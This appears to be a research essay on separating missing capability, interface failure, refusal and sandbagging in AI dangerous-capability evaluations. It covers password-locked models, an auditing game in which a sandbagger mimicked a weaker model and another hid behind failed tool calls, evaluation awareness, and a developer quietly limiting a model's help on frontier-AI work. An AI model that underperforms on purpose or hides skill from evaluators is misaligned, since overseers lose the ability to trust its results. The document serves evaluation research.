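| Number of examples needed | A handful | Thousands | Multiple-choice examples carry little information, so even a hidden skill may take hundreds |
| Original model over many attempts | Occasional success | No success | Lucky guesses look like skill; a formatting error can spoil every attempt |
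| Transfer to unseen tasks | Gains on tasks that the examples don't explain how to do | Gains only on similar tasks | A skill that training taught well also transfers |
| Same training on a model known to lack the skill | Little gain | A similar gain | The second model may simply learn more slowly |

Transfer is most informative when the training examples could not have taught the skill being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then found that training on examples from one helped recover the other. A few hundred programming answers don't teach much mathematics, so the model probably already had the mathematical skill it recovered.

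The most direct test is to fine-tune a model that lacks the skill on the same examples, though evaluators seem to do this rarely. Suppose fine-tuning on 50 worked exploits raises the number of exercises Model X solves from 20 to 45, but raises it only from 2 to 5 for a model with no hacking material in its training data. Then the examples alone don't teach much hacking. If the second model also gained 25, the examples probably taught Model X most of what it gained. The second model should match Model X in general ability and in how well it uses the scaffold, or the comparison will have the same problems as choosing a reference model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors (2026)* offers formal definitions that could make such comparisons more exact.

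### What people could do and what the model might do

How much elicitation is enough depends on what the developer wants to rule out. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two aims that call for similar techniques but different arguments. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do if real use brings out behaviour that the test didn't.

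For the first aim, a team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the argument relies on the testers having more labour and skill. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a working attack out of Model X, a lone terrorist probably can't either. The argument fails for the whole research community working over several years, because scaffolds and training methods keep improving. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but it can withdraw the model only if it has kept it on its own secure servers rather than publishing the parameters. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for this problem, with safeguards starting below the capability level considered dangerous.

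Using more contractors doesn't answer the second question. Suppose Model X scores badly in a test scaffold with clumsy tools, and its developer then installs it in an internal coding system whose tools happen to match its training. The model may perform much better there, even though nobody tried to improve it. To bound that risk, the developer needs reason to think that elicitation has removed any obstacles that might limit the model in the test but not in real use.

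Fine-tuning can supply that reason if a model that underperforms on the final tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and if training penalises this. Redwood Research gives an example in which the first condition fails. A developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the underperformance. The second condition can fail because a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to copy people might make them worse.

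### Why a plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling

Extra effort eventually stops raising the score, but that plateau is specific to the model and scaffold tested, and doesn't show that the model has reached its limit. In 2024, METR's scores with GPT-4 were flat by 500,000 tokens. Two years later, with newer models and scaffolds that summarised long runs, scores on hacking tasks were still rising at 100 times that budget.

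The rules of a test can also create a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row, to avoid spending money on unproductive loops. On three of their benchmarks, 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way, and few used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have kept the curve rising.

A curve can flatten for opposite reasons in the same test. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have lacked the skill to go further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest of UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a plateau there would show the limit of the test rather than of the models.

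An evaluator who raises the token budget in small steps can easily mistake slow growth in the score for no growth. If each doubling of the budget adds 3 points, raising it from 50 million to 51 million tokens adds less than a tenth of a point, while raising it from 50 million to 400 million adds 9 points.

The locked models show most clearly that a plateau can mislead, because their true ability is known. An evaluator could have spent weeks rewriting prompts for one of Greenblatt and colleagues' models without raising its score, and concluded that it couldn't write good code, when a single worked example would often have shown that it could. A plateau is stronger evidence of missing capability when prompting, better tools, larger budgets and fine-tuning all level off at about the same score, and when the same team has recovered most of the hidden ability in a locked model without knowing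 the password.

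## Telling sandbagging from interface failure

When fine-tuning reveals a skill that Model X already had, the evaluator still has to find out whether an awkward interface or sandbagging had hidden it. The two look alike from outside because both leave the ability intact and lower the score only under certain conditions. A password-locked model fails without its password, much as another model fails whenever the scaffold uses unfamiliar markup.

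Interface failure and sandbagging should lower scores under different conditions. An interface failure should depend on the format, tools or output length, and should affect harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic and dependent on context. Sandbagging should therefore depend on whatever gives the model a reason to hide its ability, such as a dangerous topic, signs of a test or a penalty for scoring well.

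An evaluator can vary these conditions separately. Suppose Model X attempts the same 100 exercises four times, once with each combination of scaffold and note. The scaffold is either the original or the improved one, and the note calls the exercises either routine practice or a test of dangerous capabilities. The table gives invented scores for three possible causes.

| Cause of the low score | Original scaffold, practice note | Original scaffold, danger note | New scaffold, practice note | New scaffold, danger note |
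|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface failure | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Sandbagging set off by the danger note | 45 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Sandbagging set off by the original tool format | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |

The experiment separates the first two causes, but the first and third rows are identical, so the evaluator needs control tasks to tell those causes apart. If Model X uses the original tool format well in harmless tasks but fails at the same operations in hacking exercises, the format alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

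In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) prompted Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to play a model that conceals its goals, and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note. The note said that the questions stood in for a dangerous capability, and that a high score would suggest the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43% of the questions when the note was included and on none when it wasn't. After the researchers trained the model on fictional documents that made the note more believable, the figure with the note rose to 96%, while the figure without it stayed at zero. The interface was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

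Before that training, Kimi often doubted the note and answered honestly. If a note doesn't change the score, that is only weak evidence of honesty, because the model may not have believed the note. A note can also lower a score for reasons other than sandbagging, as the unneeded weather tool did, so the evaluator should include a note of similar length on an unrelated subject as a control.

Comparing dangerous topics with harmless ones is less informative than changing the note, because a topic can affect the score in other ways. Filters also react to topics. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when software flagged a prompt sent through Claude Fable 5's programming interface, the evaluator received an outright refusal. A model may also know little about a dangerous subject because its developer removed it from the training data.

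### Wrong answers that require knowledge

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking an impairment. They use symptom validity tests, in which the person must choose among fixed answers. Someone who really can't answer will score near chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 and scores 10 or less only about once in 7,000 tests.

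*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a model spread its answers almost evenly over the options under honest conditions, but chose positions E or F 58% of the time when told to sandbag.

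Interface faults can produce both signs. If the answer key is off by one letter, a model that answers every question correctly scores zero. Models that aren't sandbagging also commonly favor one position, like the leaderboard model that got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong. A sophisticated sandbagger could imitate a normal spread of answers as well as a normal score. A hacking exercise has no answer options, so its score can't fall below chance.

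### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025 by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could spot sandbagging that someone had tried to hide. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of about the same size had to say which models sandbagged and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew was not sandbagging.

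The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking exercises from InterCode-CTF, and tic-tac-toe. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the red team supplied a hidden trigger. The red team could also give any model odd behaviors that didn't affect its scores, to mislead the blue team.

The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model, and this rule probably encouraged the team to exaggerate.

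| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
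| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, to answer like Llama 3.1 8B, so its mistakes looked genuine for a weaker model. Yew was in fact weaker and made honest mistakes, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that read transcripts for the team also treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

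Changing the prompts also gave the team misleading results. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and expected the sandbaggers to gain the most. But honest models often gained as much or more, and Cedar gained less than Yew.

The best evidence in this phase came from probes that the team had trained to tell apart a model's internal activity when it was told to be honest and when it was told to be dishonest. Cedar's readings were high on many of the tests. But the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the team didn't trust the readings enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

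In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model, then checked how much the model's score rose. With this method, the team correctly judged that Cedar was sandbagging and Maple was not, but it now misjudged Oak and finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

### The sandbagger that looked like a tool problem

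Oak underperformed on hacking exercises only when the prompt listed its tools in the usual format. A small change to the layout raised its score by 13 points. An evaluator who discovered this by accident would probably have concluded that Oak had trouble reading the usual layout. The transcripts also supported that explanation, because Oak often sandbagged by failing tool calls. The blue team noticed the failed calls but couldn't conclude much from them, since the honest reference model sometimes behaved similarly.

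The correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning score, although Oak had not sandbagged on reasoning. It was less sure about the hacking exercises, where a new prompt had raised the score by 8 points. In the second phase, the team trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious. It ran out of time before training any model on a hacking example. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak gained 35 points.

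The 35-point gain is almost three times the 13 points that the red team's trigger restored, so most of it probably didn't come from removing the sandbagging. The example may have taught Oak to use the tools better, which would have helped an honest model too. An evaluator who took the whole gain as hidden ability would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging.

A harmless task that uses tools would have been a useful control. If Oak had made its moves in tic-tac-toe without trouble, the tool format would have been a poor explanation for its failures at hacking. But the researchers left that test out for Oak because too many runs timed out.

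### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Training removes sandbagging if it brings every underperforming model up to its real ability, whether or not honest models also improve. To detect sandbagging, however, the evaluator needs a gain that honest models don't show.

Training on one correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' performance, although the researchers confirmed this for Oak only after the game. But Baobab also gained 10 points on the science test after training on one example, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves, so models could win by copying the example. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which tends to exaggerate gains in honest models.

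Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag, and all five gain at least 10 points from one demonstration. If a fifth of the 95 honest models also gain that much, an evaluator who labeled all 24 models with that gain as sandbaggers would be wrong about 19 of them. An evaluator who only wanted to measure what each model can do could use the scores after training, without deciding which models sandbagged.

The cause still matters for everything the evaluator hasn't tested. If Model X did badly because of one clumsy scaffold, its results in other scaffolds may be sound. If it was sandbagging, all its results are in doubt, including those from tests of its honesty.

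The training examples also have to resemble the test. Examples from other tests barely raised Oak's hacking score. One science example raised Cedar's by 17 points, but that was because Cedar sandbagged on so many subjects. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. So a developer needs at least one correct example for each kind of dangerous task, and possibly nobody can write one for open-ended work such as research.

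### Adding noise

Noise injection needs no worked examples. The evaluator adds small random numbers to the model's parameters and repeats the test with different amounts of noise. In an honest model, this should mostly do damage. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever keeps the score down before it destroys the skill. The evaluator then calculates

improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

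The auditing game's researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models they had only prompted to sandbag. When they tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tests where they performed well. A model that scores 40% would rise to 43.8% in the first case and 41.5% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but far too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model is sandbagging.

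Taking the best of several noisy results also pushes the ratio above 1 by luck. And noise might improve a model that isn't sandbagging by disrupting an unhelpful pattern of behavior, so even a large ratio wouldn't rule out unintentional underperformance. The method requires access to the parameters and many repeated runs, which take a lot of time and compute when each run is a long hacking exercise.

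### Training with a weak supervisor

A model may eventually be better at a task than anyone available to check its work. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch et al., 2026) tested whether a developer could still train such a model to stop sandbagging. The researchers made models that sandbagged on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore their performance through training with only weaker AI models as supervisors.

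The method that worked had two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the sandbagger on the weaker model's answers, which are often wrong but are real attempts. This stopped it from deliberately giving bad answers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the weaker model to grade its answers. Reinforcement learning without the first stage nearly always failed, because the model learned to satisfy the grader without getting more answers right.

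According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the sandbagging model was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the weakest supervisor was Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on that supervisor's answers recovered only 40% of full performance in mathematics. Both stages together recovered 88% to 99% across the three subjects. Fine-tuning alone on ten verified examples recovered 83% to 99%, so a developer who can obtain a few correct solutions may have little need for the two-stage method.

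The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. The Decoder reports that when the researchers gave the sandbagger clues about which was which, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer well during training, leaving little to correct, and then sandbag again afterwards.

A developer can use this method if it has fine-tuning access, a weaker model it trusts, and training conditions that match real use. The method would probably also fix many interface failures, since the weaker model's answers demonstrate the required format. A successful result therefore doesn't show whether the original cause was sandbagging or interface failure.

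### Changing the model's internal state

Other researchers intervene while the model runs, without changing its parameters. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. Each of the roughly 30 layers in such a model takes in a long list of numbers and adds to their values. They proposed that the early layers record the decision to sandbag along one direction in these numbers, and that a later layer uses it to select an answer.

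To find that direction, the researchers ran 40 questions under a condition in which the model answered honestly and another in which it sandbagged. The difference between the average states gives a direction *v* at each layer. They then changed the state *h* of the sandbagging model to

*h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*

where *h*·*v* is the state's position along the direction and *t* is the average position under the honest condition. Everything else in the state stays the same.

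If the change comes too early, later layers record the decision again, and if it comes too late, the model has already formed its answer. In one run, changing any one of nine neighbouring layers worked. In another, the last record of the decision came after the answer had begun to form, and changing one layer recovered only 44% of the hidden ability, while changing five recovered 76%.

Tan and colleagues tested models they had made sandbag by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A change at a single layer restored at least 70% of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. This method failed in all 15 runs with circuit-broken models, which *The Elicitation Game* had also found harder to unlock. A second method, which inserted the stored traces of a password into the model's working memory, fully restored the hidden ability in those models. A wrong password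 in the same style worked as well as the real one.

Both methods require access to the model's internals and a condition in which the model is known to answer honestly. The researchers had built that condition into their models, but an evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging usually has nothing like it. The tests also used fairly easy multiple-choice science questions, which are very different from a 200-step hacking exercise. And an evaluator with access to the model's parameters could simply fine-tune it instead. The study is more useful as an account of how sandbagging can work inside a network. In a related approach, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* switched off the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) whose connections changed most under sandbagging. This recovered hidden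 ability and left honest performance nearly intact.

Neither approach has settled whether a successful repair is evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator could compute the same kind of direction from a format that a model handles well and one that it handles badly, and changing the model's state along that direction might also raise its score on the badly handled format. All 48 models in Tan and colleagues' study were sandbaggers, so the study can't show how often the same repair would work on an honest model with an interface problem.

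### Do released models know when they are being tested?

All the sandbagging models described so far underperformed because researchers had trained or prompted them to. To sandbag on its own initiative and only in tests, a released model would first have to recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Recent models can often tell tests from real use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, UK AISI reported that every model it had compared could, when asked, tell its tests for research sabotage from real use. It was unclear whether models could act on this knowledge without mentioning it, though UK AISI saw some evidence that they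 could.

Models can also treat a conversation as a test without saying so. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user over many months. The prompt never mentioned grading, yet the descriptions repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. The model was aware of the test, but it behaved well and showed no sign of sandbagging.

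*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. The second measure could help distinguish sandbagging from interface failure. If Model X did worse on recognisable tests than on disguised ones of the same difficulty and format, the interface would be an unlikely explanation. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for dangerous capabilities.

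*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when prompts heightened their sense of being tested, and it recommends testing under a range of prompts rather than one fixed set-up. The closest thing to sandbagging on a model's own initiative comes from Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that some leading models strategically underperformed without being told to, though in scenarios built to bring out scheming.

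Haroen and colleagues looked for natural cases of a related behaviour, in which a model behaves well because someone might be watching. They gave 13 open models obvious tests with an opportunity to misbehave, and none reliably behaved well for that reason. The models usually declined to misbehave out of honesty, or misbehaved although they knew it was a test. That is mildly reassuring, but the survey tested whether models hide bad behaviour, not whether they hide skill.

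### Checks on released models

In July 2026, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in a sample of 850 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations of Claude Opus 5, which covered biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research. An AI grader marked 18 as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get more points from the test's grader but decided using it would be cheating. Declining to use it lowers the score without hiding any ability. In another, the model had trouble with its tools, said it would answer by hand, and then gave an answer that used a different set-up from the one it had described. Anthropic concluded that sandbagging had not affected the results.

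Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar check of 800 transcripts. The grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. It rated one as strange because the model wrote a malformed tool call and then gibberish. Anthropic judged that this wasn't deliberate and found nothing like it elsewhere in the sample. That judgment seems right, since a single broken tool call would do little to lower a score, but Oak also often sandbagged by writing malformed calls.

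Of the 800 transcripts, 500 came from biology and chemistry tests of a helpful-only version. If the grader could recognise every case of sandbagging, finding none in 500 would put the rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But Cedar's transcripts contained nothing the blue team could recognise as sandbagging, so the bound applies only to sandbagging that leaves visible signs. Anthropic called the audit lightweight. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes innocent-looking reasoning somewhat weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

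In one case, a developer deliberately made a released model less effective. Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Anthropic said it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure, and linked to an article titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, and noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of these safeguards. An outside evaluator who didn't know about such a limit could easily mistake it for missing skill or for sandbagging by the model. Asking the developer which limits were active would be quicker than any of the experiments above.

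### Whether findings on artificial sandbaggers carry over

The negative findings carry over better than the positive ones. Cedar alone shows that a model can hide its ability without leaving signs in its transcripts, regardless of how its sandbagging arose. One demonstration restored Cedar and Oak, but it might not restore every sandbagger. Both came from the same original model, and the red team had trained a simple rule into each. A model that sandbagged to protect a goal of its own might resist training, for instance by never producing the good answers that reinforcement learning needs to reward.

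A natural sandbagger could also be easier to catch. Cedar's training had already determined when and how it would underperform. A model without such training might have to plan its sandbagging, and the plan could show up in its written reasoning. In the auditing game's practice round, the red team made less effort to hide the sandbagging, and one sandbagger sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and wrongly accused none of the honest models. The researchers thought models of late 2025 probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without specific training, but they gave no strong assurance of this.

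Developers might also create sandbagging by accident. If a developer trains a model to stop refusing but corrects only explicit refusals, the model might learn to comply badly instead. Shallow attempts to remove dangerous knowledge could have a similar effect. The artificial models are probably similar to these cases, because a model that sandbags by accident would have a trained habit but no plan to protect it. One correct example would probably restore the model's performance.

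The more relevant experiment for a model that underperforms strategically is the one in which Ryd and colleagues let the sandbagging model tell training from real use. If a developer fine-tunes Model X on correct exploits in one environment and retests it in a visibly different one, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the new environment has its own interface problems, or that the model has resumed sandbagging.

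## Justifying a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability

No single test shows why Model X failed. Control tasks can't detect whether a model is hiding its skill, for example, and a broken practice server will still be broken after fine-tuning. But the possible explanations predict different combinations of results, so running several kinds of test can rule out more explanations than repeating one kind. In Kane's chain of inferences, these results support the explanation step.

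| Explanation | Control tasks | Changed interface | Transcripts | Fine-tuning on a few correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Passes | Little or no gain | Sensible attempts that fail at the hard step | Little gain, unless the examples teach the skill |
| Interface failure | Fails, though short tasks may miss the fault | Gain | Malformed commands, missing output, timeouts | Gain if the examples teach the format; none if the software is broken |
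| Refusal | Passes, unless the task looks harmful | Little or no gain | Refusals, or filter entries in the log | Large gain if training removes the refusals; none if an outside filter blocks the task |
| Sandbagging | Passes | No gain, unless the old format set it off | May look like honest mistakes or tool trouble | Gain if the examples resemble the test |

A model that sandbags carefully and a model that lacks the skill can have the same results in the first three columns. Both pass the control tasks, gain nothing from a better scaffold and leave transcripts full of plausible mistakes, as Cedar did in the auditing game. Of the four tests, only fine-tuning gives much chance of telling them apart.

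Refusal is the easiest explanation for a model's failure to check first. The evaluator switches off the filters, tests a helpful-only version of the model and searches the logs for any remaining refusals.

### Two tests of Model X

Suppose Model X's developer has done this, found no refusals, and now thinks there is a 60% chance that the skill is missing, a 30% chance of interface failure and a 10% chance of sandbagging. Model X then passes the control tasks, and fine-tuning on a few correct exploits doesn't raise its score. For each explanation, the developer multiplies the starting probability by the chance of each result if that explanation were true, then divides by the sum of these products for all three explanations. All the inputs are invented.

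| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of passing control tasks | Chance of no gain from fine-tuning | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.432 | 94% |
| Interface failure | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 4% |
| Sandbagging | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 2% |

After the control tasks alone, the probabilities are 79%, 9% and 12%. Sandbagging is slightly more likely than it was at the start, because passing the control tasks is mainly evidence against interface failure. The fine-tuning result then lowers the probability of sandbagging to 2%.

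That last step depends on the 0.1 in the table, the figure the developer has least reason to trust. This value is right only if a sandbagging model would improve after fine-tuning nine times out of ten, and the evidence for that comes mostly from models that researchers had made to sandbag. If a real sandbagger would resist fine-tuning half the time, the chance that the skill is missing falls to 88%. If it would resist nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 83%, and the chance of sandbagging rises to 14%.

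The calculation also assumes that the two tests fail independently. They wouldn't if, for example, the scaffold dropped the original instructions from any run longer than 100 steps. Short control tasks would miss this fault, and fine-tuning on short examples wouldn't fix it. If the control tasks missed an interface failure, the chance that fine-tuning would produce no gain might then be 0.9 instead of 0.3. With the other figures in the table unchanged, the final probability would be 87% for missing skill and 11% for interface failure.

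If the developer has made both mistakes and the right figure in each case is 0.9, the probability that Model X lacks the skill falls to 77%. That leaves a 23% chance that it can hack, about four times the original 6%. More short control tasks would hardly help, but a 200-step control task would, because it could expose the fault that the first two tests share.

Both explanations can also be partly true. The scaffold might cause half of the 80 failures and missing skill the other half, so it would be better to run the calculation separately for each type of exercise.

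### How much margin to leave

Even a correct finding applies only to the model as tested. Someone may later build a better scaffold or fine-tune the model more skilfully, so developers need a margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous.

METR shows how this could work in an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get a total *L*. The model's time horizon in hours is then

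*H* = 4ᴸ / 60

Suppose Model X completes every task at level 0, 80% at level 1, 50% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and none above that. These rates sum to 2.5, which gives a horizon of 32 minutes. METR suggests, as a very conservative bound, that a model with a horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scales it up fourfold.

Model X is only slightly under the bound. If a better scaffold raised its success rate to 80% at level 2 and 40% at level 3, the total would be 3.0 and the horizon 64 minutes. METR therefore has the developer adjust the score for likely improvements before comparing it with a threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. A developer that plans to publish the parameters has to allow for fine-tuning by strangers, and one that plans to train a larger version has to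 allow for what that version could do.

A model can also score below the threshold by chance. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer can either treat the model as above it or repeat the tests with a statistical correction for repeated testing. Without the correction, the developer could keep testing until the model happened to score low.

The one-hour bound is now useful mainly for weak models, since METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was more than 270 hours. Margins of this kind also work only for gradual improvements. If a model fails everything above level 0 because it can't use the tools, its total is 1 and its horizon is 4 minutes. Adding a one-level margin gives 16 minutes, which still looks safe, but the real horizon could be far longer. The developer has to rule out sandbagging, or a barrier that blocks the model completely, before relying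 on a margin.

### Assumptions that evaluators should state

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind a safety claim and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, it lists three assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that failure at the test tasks implies failure at the dangerous task, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

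The second assumption holds only if success at the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. It isn't necessary if Model X could get in by tricking an employee.

The third assumption is easier to justify for some threats than for others. For misuse by people, evaluators need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable if evaluators can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm by itself, evaluators have to get close to the limit of its abilities, even though it may be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to justify the assumption in this case. Later research on removing sandbagging has helped somewhat, but its methods recovered much less capability when the model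 could tell training from real use.

Developers also use today's tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions this requires. Two of them are that certain warning skills will appear before the dangerous ones, and that the gap between them will be wide enough for evaluators to notice the warning skills in time. Nobody can currently predict the size of that gap or be sure it exists.

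Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They acknowledge that nobody can yet do this for autonomous models, so the rule would halt work on the most advanced systems however well developers tested them. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without that rule, because reviewers could see which ones a finding depends on.

### What the rules and company policies require

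The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties.

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, addresses false findings of inability. Developers that sign it agree to use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation to minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. They must match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the scaffolds and tools that the developers expect people to use with the model. Their testing teams need enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals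 that lower scores. Their safety margins must allow for under-elicitation.

They also have to report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a fault affects 20% of runs, five random samples will include no affected runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

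The Code doesn't require control tasks or a second interface. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, so the standard should rise as methods improve. But a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a particular experiment is already part of the state of the art.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less specific about methods. The first version, from 2023, called for evaluators to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer before the next danger threshold. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. It also admitted that year that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The March 2025 version of the policy let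 the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 sets no particular standard for elicitation. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish a risk report every three to six months. The policy addresses underperformance more directly, warning that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It recommends that analyses of the most capable systems allow for the possibility that much of the key evidence is suspect.

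OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Taken literally, this means a low score can never establish an upper limit without further argument. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a research category, which means the company is still developing threat models and tests for it. The listing doesn't oblige OpenAI to rule out sandbagging before reporting that a model lacks some other capability.

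Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on tests for dangerous capabilities. The company's 2025 paper on technical safety leaves open how much elicitation is enough.

### Findings from 2026

Refusal does not explain Claude Opus 5's low result in Anthropic's influence-campaign test, because the result came from a helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic also checked 850 transcripts for sandbagging, but they came from tests on other subjects. Neither check shows whether the model had trouble with the interface.

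In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the ability to automate entry-level AI research. The announcement gives no evidence against interface failure or sandbagging. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. If the report's argument is sound, a mistake about the model's research skills matters less.

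In July, OpenAI reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's outside test of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not set a firm upper limit on the model's capability because of disputed runs.

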